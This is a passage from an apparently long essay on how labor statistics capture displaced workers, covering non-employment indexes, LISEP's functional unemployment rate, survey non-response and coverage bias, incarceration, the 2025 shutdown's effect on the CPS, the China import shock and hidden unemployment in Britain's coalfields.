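Christopher Flinn and James Heckman ran an early version of this test in *Are Unemployment and Out of the Labor Force Behaviorally Distinct Labor Force States?* (1983). They used the work histories of young American men who had left school to estimate how quickly the men moved into jobs from unemployment and from outside the labor force. The unemployed men found work faster, and Flinn and Heckman rejected the hypothesis that the two states were the same. This supports counting job seekers separately, at least for young men, but it doesn't show that everyone outside the labor force is alike.

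Stephen Jones and Craig Riddell divided that group in *The Measurement of Unemployment* (1999). Their data came from a supplement to Canada's monthly labor force survey that asked people without jobs whether they wanted one, and if so why they weren't looking. Let p(A→B) be the chance that someone in group A this month is in group B next month. People who want a job but aren't searching (W) are equivalent to people who don't want one (N) if

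p(W→employed) = p(N→employed) and p(W→unemployed) = p(N→unemployed)

People who want work but aren't searching for it are equivalent to the unemployed if both groups have the same chance of getting a job and the same chance of ceasing to want one. Jones and Riddell found that neither condition held. People who wanted a job but weren't searching moved into work more often than those who didn't want one, but less often than the unemployed. Within this group, people who were waiting, for example for a recall or an employer's reply, behaved much like the unemployed.

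This makes it hard to defend any single line between unemployment and being outside the labor force. The search test puts people with quite good job prospects in the same category as people with none, while a test based on wanting a job would combine groups that Jones and Riddell could tell apart. Recent work history may be more informative than either test. Marianna Kudlyak and Fabian Lange followed people through several consecutive months of the CPS. Among people outside the labor force, those who had been employed in the previous two months had about a 25% chance of having a job the next month, compared with about 2% for those who had been outside the labor force throughout.

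The test also has a weakness when overall demand for labor falls. If 25% of job seekers and 5% of other non-workers find a job each month, and the job seekers' chance then drops to 5%, the two groups pass the test for equivalence because looking for work has stopped helping. A statistician might wrongly conclude that the distinction between them had never mattered much. We'd learn more from tracking each group's chance of finding a job than from testing only whether the chances differ.

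### The Non-Employment Index

Instead of drawing a line, Andreas Hornstein, Kudlyak and Lange proposed in *Measuring Resource Utilization in the Labor Market* (2014) that everyone without a job should count to some degree. Their Non-Employment Index divides non-workers into groups, including the short-term unemployed, the long-term unemployed, people who want a job, students, retired people and people with disabilities. It gives each group a weight based on how often its members have historically moved into work:

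weight of a group = its average chance of moving into a job ÷ the chance for the short-term unemployed

index = sum over groups of (weight × number of people in the group) ÷ covered population × 100

The short-term unemployed are the most likely to find work, so they have a weight of 1. A group that finds work half as often has a weight of 0.5. Retired people have a very low weight, but there are so many of them that they still contribute something.

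For its intended purpose, this measure is a clear improvement on U-5. It has no 12-month limit, and it includes people who say they don't want a job, some of whom start one the next month. In a normal month, more Americans move into work from outside the labor force than from unemployment, because the group outside is much larger. An estimate of spare labor that leaves out people outside the labor force therefore misses much of the supply.

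It works much less well for people whom nobody would hire. In the earlier example of a town of 100 adults, 60 are employed, 4 are searching and 36 are doing neither. Two of the 36 are marginally attached and 34 don't want a job. Suppose job seekers have a weight of 1, people who want a job 0.5 and everyone else without a job 0.1. Then five employed clerks lose their jobs to software and gradually give up looking for work.

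| | Index | U-3 | U-5 | Employment-population ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the clerks lose their jobs | 8.4 | 6.3% | 9.1% | 60% |
| The clerks look for work | 13.4 | 14.1% | 16.7% | 55% |
| They stop looking but still want a job | 10.9 | 6.8% | 16.7% | 55% |
| They no longer say they want a job | 8.9 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 55% |
| Statisticians give them their own weight of zero | 8.4 | 6.8% | 9.8% | 55% |

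The index jumps when the clerks lose their jobs and stays up after they stop searching, when the official rate has already dropped back. But most of the increase disappears when they say they no longer want work. In the last row, statisticians have noticed that former clerks never get hired and have corrected the weights. The correction makes the index a more accurate measure of spare labor, since the clerks aren't effectively available, but it also returns the index to exactly where it started, even though the town has permanently lost a twelfth of its jobs.

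Updating the weights wouldn't help with a general decline in hiring either. Each weight is a group's chance of finding a job relative to that of the short-term unemployed, so if everyone's chance halved, the weights would stay the same. The index would rise only as people accumulated in the groups without work.

The difference between the unweighted share of people without jobs and the index may be more useful here than the index itself. In the example, it rises from 31.6 (40 − 8.4) to 36.6 (45 − 8.4), so it captures all five clerks. It would need to cover a fixed age range, or it would mostly track retirement. Even then, transition rates alone can't show why someone has a low chance of taking a job. Employers may not want the person, or the person may be ill, caring for someone or rich enough not to need a job.

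### Functional unemployment

The Ludwig Institute for Shared Economic Prosperity, or LISEP, a research organization whose chairman is the former bank regulator Gene Ludwig, takes a different approach and asks whether people have an adequate job. Its True Rate of Unemployment, which it also calls the functional unemployment rate, is the percentage of the labor force in any of three situations:

- they have no job and are looking for one
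- they want a full-time job, of at least 35 hours a week, but don't have one
- they earn less than $26,000 a year before tax, in 2025 dollars

The threshold equals $12.50 an hour for someone who works 40 hours a week all year. Neither U-3 nor U-6 includes anyone just because of low pay (The Intellectualist, 2026, *Nearly One in Four in U.S. Labor Force Is Functionally Unemployed*).

LISEP's functional unemployment rate reached 24.9% in July 2026, according to its August release, *Functional Unemployment Up for Fourth Consecutive Month, Says Ludwig Institute*. The rate had risen by 1.3 percentage points since March, while official unemployment had fallen. Ludwig said that four months of increases "begin to tell a story". Ma (2026), in *The official jobless rate has been falling*, contrasted LISEP's figures with the view of Federal Reserve policymakers that the economy was at or near full employment.

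The rate fell for the next three months. LISEP's *Functional Unemployment Continues Downward Trend, Says Ludwig Institute* (2026) reported that October's rate was the lowest since January 2025, and The Intellectualist put it at 23.5%. Some of the movement is probably sampling noise, since in July alone the women's rate rose by 1.6 points, to 31.0%, while the men's fell by 0.9 point, to 19.5%.

Critics object to calling this unemployment, and the figures support them. In October, official unemployment accounted for 4.1 of the 23.5 points, and involuntary part-time workers, by the Bureau's count, made up another 2.8. The remaining people, over 16 points or roughly 28 million, are included because they earn too little. LISEP's definition, as worded, also seems to include a student who earns $9,000 from a weekend job and doesn't want more hours. Low pay is a problem that deserves its own statistic,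 but a cook earning $25,000 is doing work her restaurant relies on, so her low wage is weak evidence about her economic relevance.

The larger problem with using LISEP's measure to find people who have given up is its denominator. LISEP divides by the labor force, as the official rate does, so the rate falls when a low-paid worker leaves the labor force. If 25 of 100 people in the labor force are functionally unemployed and 5 of those 25 drop out, the rate falls from 25% to 20 ÷ 95, or 21.1%. Something similar seems to have happened among Hispanic Americans in October 2024. LISEP's *Living-wage job prospects mixed across demographic categories* reported that their functional unemployment rate fell from 28.2% to 27.9%, while the share of the Hispanic population without functional employment rose from 51.1% to 51.7%. LISEP attributed the difference to low earners leaving the workforce.

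That second figure comes from LISEP's population-based version, which does include people outside the labor force. For the whole country it was 53.8% in July 2026, up 0.8 point since the start of the year. LISEP describes it as a share of the working-age population, but the numbers fit only if that includes retired people. With the functional unemployment rate and the participation rate written as fractions,

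share without functional employment = 1 − participation rate × (1 − functional unemployment rate)

For July this gives 1 − 0.614 × (1 − 0.249), or 53.9%, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. People outside the labor force, including many pensioners, account for about 39 percentage points of that. The same formula gives about 52.6% for October, so the population-based version probably improved in the autumn as well.

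Of the measures with a living-wage threshold, the population-based one detects exits better because it doesn't fall when people stop looking for work. But it rises as the population ages, even if every worker keeps a well-paid job. Limiting it to people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of that effect, and reporting low-paid workers and people without jobs separately would show which group had grown.

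## Whom do the surveys miss?

The employment-population ratio still counts people after they give up looking for work, but only if interviewers reach them or the weights represent them correctly. The share of eligible households taking part in the Current Population Survey fell from about 90% in 2013 to 64% in November 2025. If people tend to stop answering the survey when they stop working, weighting can't make up for the missing households, and the published ratio can stay high while fewer people have jobs.

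### Ways to go missing

The CPS excludes prisoners, nursing home residents, and people who have emigrated or died by design. A national employment rate should describe the people who live in the country, so leaving out emigrants and the dead isn't an error. But the rate goes up when people without jobs leave the population, as in the earlier example of a town of 100 adults.

The survey also misses some people it is meant to cover. The Census Bureau draws its sample from a master list of addresses, and its technical manual for the survey, *Current Population Survey* (2019), warns that the list can lack newly built homes and mobile homes that have moved. Interviewers can also miss people at the addresses they visit, because one adult usually answers for the whole household and might not mention a nephew who sleeps on the sofa most nights.

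Surveys also miss people through non-response, when an eligible household gives no interview. Between December 2014 and December 2017, 12% to 15% of eligible households did not respond each month, and about two-thirds of these had refused. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys* lists the time an interview takes and fears about privacy among the reasons. A household can also cooperate at first and then stop, since it is due for interviews in four consecutive months and, after an eight-month break, in four more.

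### From missing people to a wrong employment rate

Statisticians track missing people with the coverage ratio:

coverage ratio = size of a group estimated from the sample ÷ size of the group in updated census figures

In an example from the Census Bureau's *Coverage Ratios* (2023), a coverage ratio of 0.95 for men in their fifties means that the sample yields 95% as many of them as the census figures do. Between 2014 and 2017, the ratio was 0.87 to 0.90 for all adults, 0.77 to 0.82 for Black people and 0.79 to 0.84 for Hispanic people.

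The coverage ratio mostly doesn't reflect non-response, because statisticians calculate it after raising the weights of households that answered to make up for households in the same kind of area that didn't. The response rate can therefore fall sharply with little change in the coverage ratio. If the coverage ratio is 0.90 and 68% of eligible households respond, the interviews directly cover only about 61% of the population (0.90 × 0.68).

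A later adjustment scales each group up to its official size. With a coverage ratio of 0.75, every three men in the sample count as four. This corrects the number of men, but it assumes that the men the survey missed are employed at the same rate as the men it reached.

Let m be the share of people missed, R the employment rate of the people reached and S the employment rate of the people missed. The actual rate is a weighted average of R and S, while the published rate is R, so

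bias = R − [(1 − m) × R + m × S] = m × (R − S)

Suppose the survey misses 30% of people, and that 65% of those reached and 45% of those missed have jobs. The bias is 0.30 × (65 − 45), or 6 percentage points. The published rate is 65% and the actual rate is 59%. (R and S should describe people of the same age, sex and race, because the weights already correct for differences in those.)

A constant bias does little harm to anyone looking for a trend. A growing one can hide the trend completely:

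| Share missed | Employment rate of people reached | Employment rate of people missed | Published rate | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 45% | 65% | 63% |
| 20% | 65% | 45% | 65% | 61% |
| 30% | 65% | 45% | 65% | 59% |

The actual rate falls by four points while the published rate stays the same, but only if the newly missing people are as unlikely to work as those who were missing from the start. If 65% of the newly missing people have jobs instead, the employment rate among everyone missed rises to 58.3%, and the bias stays at 2 points even though the survey now misses three times as many people.

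A low response rate therefore doesn't prove by itself that a survey is biased. The Bureau of Labor Statistics warns on its page about response rates that they "don't relate well to nonresponse bias". The Census Bureau's manual cites research that found little bias from nonresponse, particularly in the unemployment rate, but that research dates from 1997 to 2012, when around nine in ten households still answered.

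### The men in prison

Prisoners are the easiest missing group to put into the formula, because we know how many there are and that they have no jobs on the open labor market. Western and Pettit (2010), in *Incarceration & social inequality*, looked at Black men aged 20 to 34 who hadn't finished high school. According to the household survey, about 40% of them had jobs in 2008, but 37% of the whole group was in prison or jail. The bias is 0.37 × (40 − 0), or about 15 points, so the employment rate for the whole group was about 25%, lower than the share in prison or jail.

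Leaving out inmates also hid a rise in joblessness among young Black men. Western (2004), in *Incarceration and Invisible Inequality*, added inmates to the jobless and members of the armed forces to the employed. Among Black men aged 22 to 30, joblessness in the household data was 22.9% in 1980 and 23.7% in 2000. With inmates included, it rose from 26.7% to 32.4%. For those who had never been to college, including inmates raised the 2000 figure from 29.9% to 42.1%. Western did not count prison work as employment, because inmates can't quit to look for another job and minimum-wage law doesn't cover them. *Incarceration and Racial Inequality in Men's Employment*, which combined prison and jail surveys with the CPS, found that employment among young Black men without a high school diploma fell steadily from 1982 to 1996, even when national unemployment was very low.

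This doesn't show that employers had stopped needing these men. Sentencing policy put many of them in prison, and some would otherwise have had jobs. Prison also hurts people's job prospects after release. Western and Pettit describe an experiment by the sociologist Devah Pager, who sent out pairs of fake job seekers and found that a criminal record cut employers' callbacks by about half.

### Checking the survey against a census

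It's much harder to learn about people who belong in the survey but aren't in it. Schmitt and Baker (2006), in *Missing Inaction*, used the 2000 census, which had a response rate of almost 99%. The coverage ratio of the CPS that year was about 92%. If the people missing from the CPS worked less than those it covered, the census should show a lower employment rate than the CPS.

It did, but the raw comparison isn't fair. People filled in the census form themselves, and many described their situation differently from how a trained interviewer would have classified it. The Census Bureau had matched the forms of people who had also answered the CPS in early 2000. Of those who reported a job on the census form, 92.9% had one according to the CPS. So did 32.0% of those who called themselves unemployed and 14.6% of those who put themselves outside the labor force. Schmitt and Baker applied these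 percentages to the census results:

0.929 × 61.2% + 0.320 × 3.7% + 0.146 × 35.0% = 63.1%

The CPS put the employment rate at 64.5% for March and April 2000, which seemed to be 1.4 percentage points too high. For comparison, the rate falls by 1.5 to 2 points in a typical recession. The bias equals the share of people missing, 0.079, times the difference between the CPS rate and the missing people's employment rate, S. Solving 1.4 = 0.079 × (64.5 − S) gives an S of about 47%.

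The gap was 1.7 points for men and 0.9 for women. It exceeded 7 points for Black men aged 20 to 24 and reached 9 points for Hispanic women of the same age. It was generally widest in groups with low coverage, as one would expect if missing people were the cause.

The result depends heavily on the correction, which removed 1.9 points of a 3.3-point gap. The correction is based on people who answered both the census and the CPS, and it may not fit people who would never answer the CPS. Schmitt and Baker had no access to the confidential matched records, so they couldn't calculate the correction's margin of error. The method clearly fails for some small groups. It implies that −1% of the missing Black teenage men had jobs, and it gives Hispanic teenage men a higher employment rate in the census (51.2%) than in the CPS (42.8%). The national estimate is more believable. Schmitt and Baker argue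 that it is, if anything, too low, because the CPS respondents whom the Census Bureau couldn't match worked less than those it could.

Later that year, Schmitt and Baker (2006), in *The Impact of Undercounting in the Current Population Survey*, estimated how the bias had changed. Coverage fell from 93.0% in 1986 to 89.7% in 2005. If the missing people's employment rate stayed constant, the survey's overstatement of employment grew from 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points overall and from 2.5 to 3.5 points for Black men. An extra 0.6 point over 19 years could hide a slow decline in employment but not a sharp one. But if displaced workers became harder to reach, the missing people's employment rate would fall, and the bias would grow faster than this calculation implies.

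### People who vanish between interviews

A census comes only once a decade. Cai and Baker (2021), in *Masking Real Unemployment*, instead used the repeated interviews in the CPS from 2003 to 2019. If a woman answers in March and May but not in April, her other answers are a good guide to what she was doing in April.

Among people aged 16 to 54, those without a job were more likely to go missing from the survey than those with one. After adjustment for age, race, education, state and other characteristics, 5.1% of people with a job were missing the next month, compared with 6.6% of unemployed people and 7.8% of people outside the labor force. Across all ages, without these adjustments, people outside the labor force were slightly less likely than workers to go missing, probably because retired people are often at home.

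Cai and Baker then filled in the missing answers by multiple imputation, which means replacing each gap several times with statistically plausible values and averaging the results. They estimated an unemployment rate of 14.5% among the missing people, compared with 6.1% in the published data. Finally, they assumed that people outside the survey's coverage resembled these temporarily missing people of the same race, sex and age, and calculated for each such group

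adjusted rate = coverage ratio × observed rate + (1 − coverage ratio) × estimated rate of the missing people

| Average, 2003–2019 | Published | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, everyone | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Unemployment rate, Black men | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Participation rate, everyone | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Employment-population ratio, everyone | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Employment-population ratio, Black men | 57.5% | 55.6% |
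| Employment-population ratio, white women | 55.6% | 56.3% |

Adjusting for the people the survey misses raises the unemployment rate by 0.7 percentage points overall and by 2.8 points for Black men, of whom the survey covered only 69%. But the national employment-population ratio hardly changes, because the missing people were about as likely to have jobs as the people surveyed. Those without jobs were more likely to be looking for work. For white women, the adjustment raises the ratio.

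This is hard to reconcile with the 1.4-point overstatement from the census comparison. One likely reason is that Cai and Baker had earlier answers for only about a third of non-respondents. The census reached many people who never answer the CPS, and Cai and Baker acknowledge that their method understates the problem if those people work less than people who miss only some interviews.

The method could also err in the other direction. The CPS follows addresses, not people, so some of those who drop out of the survey have moved, perhaps to take a job, and interviewers talk to the new residents instead. Someone in the first week of a new job may also be too busy for an interview.

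For detecting a decline in work, changes in the error over time matter more than its average. Cai and Baker estimate that the published employment-population ratio was generally too low before 2015, at first by about half a percentage point, and too high from 2016 to 2019. A change in that direction makes the trend in employment look better than it was.

### Different answers from the same people

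Even people who take part every month don't always give consistent answers. Ahn and Hamilton (2019), in *Measuring Labor-Force Participation and the Incidence and Duration of Unemployment*, examined CPS data from July 2001 to February 2020. Each month, some households have their first interview and others their eighth. The unemployment rate averaged 6.6% in first interviews and 5.7% in eighth interviews, and participation averaged 65.8% and 64.2%. The Census Bureau chooses households at random, so both groups should have about the same rates. Ahn and Hamilton think people who are unemployed or work only part-time feel some stigma about it and become less engaged as the interviews go on.

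Many answers also contradict earlier ones. Of the people counted as outside the labor force at their first interview and unemployed at their second, two-thirds said at the second that they had been looking for work for more than four weeks, and about one in six said they had been looking for one or two years. Ahn and Hamilton conclude that many of these people were job seekers all along. They found that people in this position later got jobs about as often as the officially unemployed.

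After correcting for these contradictions and for missing people, Ahn and Hamilton estimated that the unemployment rate was on average 2.0 points higher than the official rate, and the participation rate 2.1 points higher. In a covered population of 275.7 million, 2.1 points is 5.8 million people, so the official data may overstate the number of people who have left the labor force. Ahn and Hamilton also found that participation fell slightly less over the period they studied than in the official series.

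The size of the correction depends on treating first interviews as the most accurate and on often trusting what people later recall over what they reported a month before. Some people probably count time they spent looking for work while they still had a job, and for them the official classification would be right.

These errors affect the employment-population ratio less, since most of them concern who counts as looking for work. Adding Ahn and Hamilton's average corrections to the official participation and unemployment rates for October 2026 raises the ratio from 59.3% to 0.640 × (1 − 0.061), or 60.1%.

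### Britain and the missing workers

The bias formula gives a negative result when the people missed are more likely to have jobs than the people reached. This can happen because someone with two jobs is rarely home when an interviewer calls. Suppose a survey misses 30% of adults, and that 60% of those reached and 65% of those missed have jobs. The published employment rate is then 1.5 points too low. In a country with 40 million adults, the survey would undercount workers by 600,000.

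Britain's Labour Force Survey, the counterpart of the CPS, shrank enough for such errors to matter. Office for National Statistics figures in Shaping Tomorrow's *After the Survey* (2026) imply that responses fell from about 84,000 in the last quarter of 2019 to about 44,000 in the third quarter of 2023. If workers were more likely than others to stop responding, the survey overstated the number of people outside the labor force, and the government was trying to explain an exit that was smaller than it appeared. The response totals don't show whether this happened, because they don't record who stopped answering.

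By the last quarter of 2025, responses had recovered to about 78,000. The statistics office still labels the results "official statistics in development" and recommends using them alongside payroll tax records and the count of people claiming unemployment-related benefits. It aims to base its headline figures on a redesigned survey in 2027. The recovery can distort the trend. If the people who came back were more likely to be employed than those who had answered all along, the measured employment rate would rise even with no change in actual employment.

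### When the population total is wrong

Weighting requires an independent estimate of how many people there are, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) calls a population control. The Census Bureau produces these estimates from the last census and data on births, deaths and migration. Migration is the hardest part to estimate.

The January 2025 update, which reflected higher estimates of immigration, added 2.9 million people aged 16 and over to the covered population. It raised the number of employed people by 2.0 million and the number of unemployed people by 105,000, according to Bureau text quoted in MishTalk's blog post *More nonsense on the alleged surge in US born employment*. The Bureau didn't revise earlier months, so the official series shows a one-month jump in employment that never took place. The employment-population ratio also rose slightly, because about 69% of the added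 people had jobs, compared with roughly 60% of the population.

A year later the correction went the other way. The economist Jed Kolko reports in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates* that the Census Bureau estimated net immigration at 1.3 million in the year to July 2025, down from 2.7 million the year before. He expected the 2026 update to remove 724,000 people from the survey's population. That update lowered measured participation by 0.4 point.

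Immigration can also distort the data between updates. The weights have to match population totals for Hispanic people, but not for immigrants separately. If Hispanic immigrants leave the country or stop responding, the remaining Hispanic respondents, including those born in the United States, get larger weights. The National Foundation for American Policy (2026) found that the weights on both immigrant and US-born Hispanic respondents rose by 8.1% between January and December 2025. This inflated the number of US-born workers in the data.

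In January 2026, the survey implausibly showed the US-born adult population falling by 664,000 in one month and the foreign-born population rising by 830,000. The National Foundation for American Policy saw no reason to believe either figure. *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought* (2026), published by the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors lower immigration, found that under the new weights the immigrant population had shrunk less since January 2025 than the monthly data had shown.

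The surveys miss both immigrants who have left the country and those who are still here but avoid government interviewers, though only the latter still belong in the employment-population ratio.

### The American survey since the 2025 shutdown

The federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12, 2025 stopped all work on the CPS. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* explains that interviewers didn't go back to collect the October data, so the series has a permanent gap. November's response rate was 64.0%, the lowest on record, compared with an average of 68.4% over the previous 12 months. A quarter of the sample was new that month, twice the usual share, and first interviews take longer and usually require a visit.

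The Bureau of Labor Statistics normally treated a monthly change of 0.21 percentage point in the unemployment rate as statistically significant, but for November 2025 it required 0.26 percentage point. The yearly comparisons in the November 2026 jobs report therefore start from a month with unusually imprecise estimates.

Miller and Pitts (2026) found in *More than Missing Data*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta analysis, that by February 2026 the response rate had returned to its earlier trend, a decline of more than two percentage points a year. But households that had joined before the shutdown answered more often than expected, while those that joined afterwards answered less often than expected in 12 of 13 comparisons. The Census Bureau hadn't sent its usual introductory letters before the November interviews, which may explain the poor start, but response among new households stayed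 low after the letters resumed. The last pre-shutdown households leave the sample by January 2027. If newer households keep answering less, the overall response rate will then fall faster.

The survey's sample was already small for its task. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes in its *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026) that the sample of 60,000 eligible households is the same size as in 1981, although the population has grown by 61%. Each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. A tenth of a percentage point on the unemployment rate is about 170,000 people, so fewer than 50 respondents can move the rate by that much. A 0.18-point change could once be detected in a single month but now takes two months of data to confirm.

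More interviews would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't remove bias if the same kinds of people kept refusing. About a third of households don't answer. If the employment rate of people in those households is 3 points lower than the weights assume, the published employment-population ratio is about one point too high. By comparison, the published ratio stayed within a 0.4-point range from May to November 2026. The GAO (2026), the congressional audit office, found that the Bureau met its goals for precision and revisions from fiscal 2020 to 2025 (it relaxed one of them during the pandemic), but meeting a precision goal doesn't rule out bias.

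The two agencies that run the CPS hope an online questionnaire will bring back people who won't talk to an interviewer. In 2025 they tested one on 8,000 new respondents and 8,000 who had recently finished their eight months in the survey. Response to the CPS was still declining in November 2026, when the agencies scheduled a public update on the project, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

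People may answer a question about job search differently on the online form than in conversation. The Bureau therefore wants to run a second survey of 45,000 households alongside the official one for about 18 months before switching, as part of a plan that would cost about $60 million a year. Without that overlap, if the number of people outside the labor force jumped in the year of the switch, economists would have no good way to tell whether the cause was the new form or a real loss of work.

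## Where did displaced workers go in earlier shocks?

When Chinese imports destroyed factory jobs in parts of the United States, unemployment there rose, but the share of people outside the labor force rose about two and a half times as much. When Britain closed most of its coal mines, recorded unemployment in the mining areas didn't rise. We know from import records and pit closures that jobs disappeared in both cases, so we can check which labor statistics reflected the loss.

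### American areas exposed to Chinese imports

Chinese products went from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, studied what this did to the places that had been making the same things. They divided the country into 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. Some zones specialized in goods such as toys, luggage or rubber footwear, for which China supplied over 40% of US imports by 2007. Others made things that China hardly exported. They measured each area's exposure as

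exposure = sum over industries of (area's share of the industry's US jobs × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the area

An area with 50,000 workers and 2% of the country's toy-making jobs would have an exposure of $2,000 per worker if toy imports from China grew by $5 billion.

Imports might have grown because American toy factories were failing for another reason, so import growth alone doesn't prove that China caused the job losses. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the growth they could predict from China's sales of the same goods to eight other high-income countries. If those countries were also buying many more Chinese toys, the cause was probably in China. Other methods, with weaker assumptions, gave similar results.

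For each extra $1,000 of imports per worker over a decade, the shares of people aged 16 to 64 changed as follows, in percentage points:

| | Everyone | Some college education | No college education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | −0.77 | −0.42 | −1.11 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

The unemployment rate rose, but it understated the job losses. In an area where 700 of every 1,000 working-age people have jobs and 45 are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 6.0%. An extra $1,000 of imports per worker removes about eight of those jobs and adds about two people to the unemployed, which raises the rate to 6.4%. If everyone left without work as a result looked for a job, the rate would rise to 7.1%.

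The number of unemployed people rose by 4.9%, while the number outside the labor force rose by only 2.1% because that group was much larger to begin with. An analyst looking for unusual percentage changes might therefore spot the shock first in the unemployment figures, and then badly underestimate how many people it had put out of work. The underestimate would be largest for people aged 50 to 64, among whom 84% of the fall in employment showed up outside the labor force, compared with 68% among those aged 16 to 34.

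Benefit payments partly show how people got by. About a tenth of those who lost work seem to have ended up on Social Security Disability Insurance, the federal program for people whose health keeps them from working. For each $1,000 of import exposure, yearly disability payments rose by $8.40 per resident. Unemployment benefits rose by about $3.40, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Payments from Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for people who lose their jobs to foreign competition, rose by 23 cents, so tracking them would have shown almost none of the China shock's effect on workers.

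Pay in the affected industries was another poor guide. Average weekly earnings in manufacturing didn't measurably fall, possibly because factories kept their most productive workers and laid off the others, which keeps the average up. Earnings fell by about 0.8% in the rest of the local economy, where former factory workers were competing for jobs and people had less to spend. Household income reflected both the lost jobs and the lower pay. Wage and salary income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, and benefits replaced only a small part of that.

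Autor and colleagues found no clear evidence that people left exposed areas, although economists had expected many to do so. Population grew more slowly in those areas in a simple comparison, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for regional trends and other local characteristics. Their estimates are too imprecise to rule out some migration. If nearly everyone stayed, the local employment-population ratio had a stable denominator, which is one reason it captured the job losses so well.

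The losses also lasted much longer than those in a normal recession. In *The China shock* (2016), Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported that local unemployment stayed high and labor force participation stayed low for at least ten years after the shock began. Unemployment therefore doesn't always fall back once people give up looking for work. Imports kept growing until about 2010, so people who had just lost their jobs may have kept replacing those who stopped looking.

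*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) extended the data to 2019. Employment rates and income per person were still depressed in the exposed areas, nine years after import growth had leveled off. Competition from China had lowered the share of people with manufacturing jobs by 1.54 percentage points. Other industries absorbed very little of that loss, and 86% of it, or about 1.3 points, showed up as a lower overall employment rate. In a published comment on the paper, Bertrand (2021) noted that the expected migration to places with better job prospects had largely not happened.

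A critique from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) argues that this research has been "widely misunderstood", particularly by people who blame trade with China for a general loss of American jobs. The method compares more exposed areas with less exposed ones, so it can't measure effects, good or bad, that trade had on the whole country at once, or how many jobs the United States lost in total. This limit matters much less for the narrower question of which statistics changed in the places that were hit. But the method couldn't measure the effects of a shock that hit every area equally hard, because there would be no less exposed areas for comparison.

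### Britain's coalfields

Employment in Britain's coal industry fell from about 280,000 in the early 1980s to about 15,000 by the mid-1990s, according to Times Higher Education's *King Coal is an unhealthy soul*. Yet registered unemployment, the number of people claiming unemployment benefits, hadn't risen in the coalfields. In *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline*, Beatty and Fothergill (1996) tried to find out where the miners had gone.

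They used census data to draw up accounts in which every lost job has to turn up somewhere. In simplified form, for men of working age:

mining jobs lost + growth in the male population before migration = net out-migration + extra commuting to jobs elsewhere + new local jobs + rise in men outside the labor force + rise in unemployment

Suppose a coalfield loses 1,000 mining jobs and its population would otherwise have stayed the same. If 250 men move away, 150 commute to jobs elsewhere, 200 find new jobs nearby and 400 leave the labor force, unemployment doesn't change at all. (These figures are invented, but they show how a huge loss of work can leave the official count where it was.)

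Migration was substantial this time. The English and Welsh coalfields lost a net one in 11 of their working-age men between 1981 and 1991, and pit villages lost one in nine. Many of the men who stayed left the labor force while more local women took paid jobs, so a combined employment rate would have concealed part of the fall in men's employment. Beatty and Fothergill estimated that male unemployment in these areas could have been 30% if the official count had included groups such as the permanently sick, the early retired and men on government training schemes.

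Sickness benefits played such a large role because people out of work in Britain can claim either unemployment benefits, which require them to look for a job, or incapacity benefits, which generally don't, but not both. A redundant miner with a bad back might well qualify for incapacity benefits, which often paid a little more and had fewer conditions. He then dropped out of the claimant count, and if he also stopped looking for work, he dropped out of the survey measure of unemployment too.

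Nationally, the number of people on incapacity benefits rose from about 750,000 at the end of the 1970s to about 2.5 million in the early 2000s. *The Real Level of Unemployment 2022* (Beatty, Fothergill and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the increase in the old industrial areas to former miners, steelworkers and other redundant workers, most of them men. Nearly all of these men have since reached retirement age, but claimant numbers stayed high because younger people in the same areas replaced them on the benefits.

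To estimate how many claimants would have jobs in a stronger economy, Beatty and colleagues start from the claimant rate in prosperous parts of southern England, which they treat as having full employment. They then adjust it for differences in health, using death rates that already allow for the age of the population:

expected claimant rate = claimant rate in the prosperous South × (district's death rate ÷ death rate in the prosperous South)

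hidden unemployment = (actual claimant rate − expected claimant rate) × working-age population

If 4% of working-age people in the South claim sickness benefits and a Welsh district has a death rate 25% higher, we would expect 5% of working-age people there to claim. If 12% do, the extra 7% count as hidden unemployed.

For early 2022, the latest year estimated, this gives 790,000 hidden unemployed people in Great Britain, out of 2.57 million on incapacity benefits. Adding the 1.55 million people who were claiming unemployment benefits brings total unemployment to 2.34 million, or 5.8% of the working-age population, compared with 1.31 million in the official survey. Hidden unemployment made up 69% of the estimated total in Neath Port Talbot, in South Wales, and 19% in London. The national estimate of hidden unemployment was 1.02 million in 1997 and peaked at 1.15 million in 2002, although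 a change of method in 2017 means the older figures are not quite comparable.

Many of these people were ill. Mining and steelmaking damage people's health, and a man who can't lift or breathe properly arguably isn't unemployed in the ordinary sense. Beatty and colleagues agree that the illnesses are real and the claims aren't fraudulent, but they argue that people with the same health problems often have jobs in places where employers are short of staff. Where jobs are scarce, employers can choose healthier applicants. Beatty and colleagues add that general health was improving while the number of claimants more than tripled, and that the benefits hadn't become more generous in real terms.

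I find the reply convincing as an explanation of why so many extra claims appeared in places that had lost their industries.

The exact number is much less certain. Death rates are a crude stand-in for back pain or depression, which keep many people out of work without killing them. The calculation also doesn't adjust the claimant rate itself for age, so it may overstate hidden unemployment in a seaside town where many people are in their early sixties. It could also understate hidden unemployment. If losing work damages people's health and shortens their lives, the higher death rate raises the expected number of claimants, and the method then counts some illness caused by joblessness as ordinary illness.

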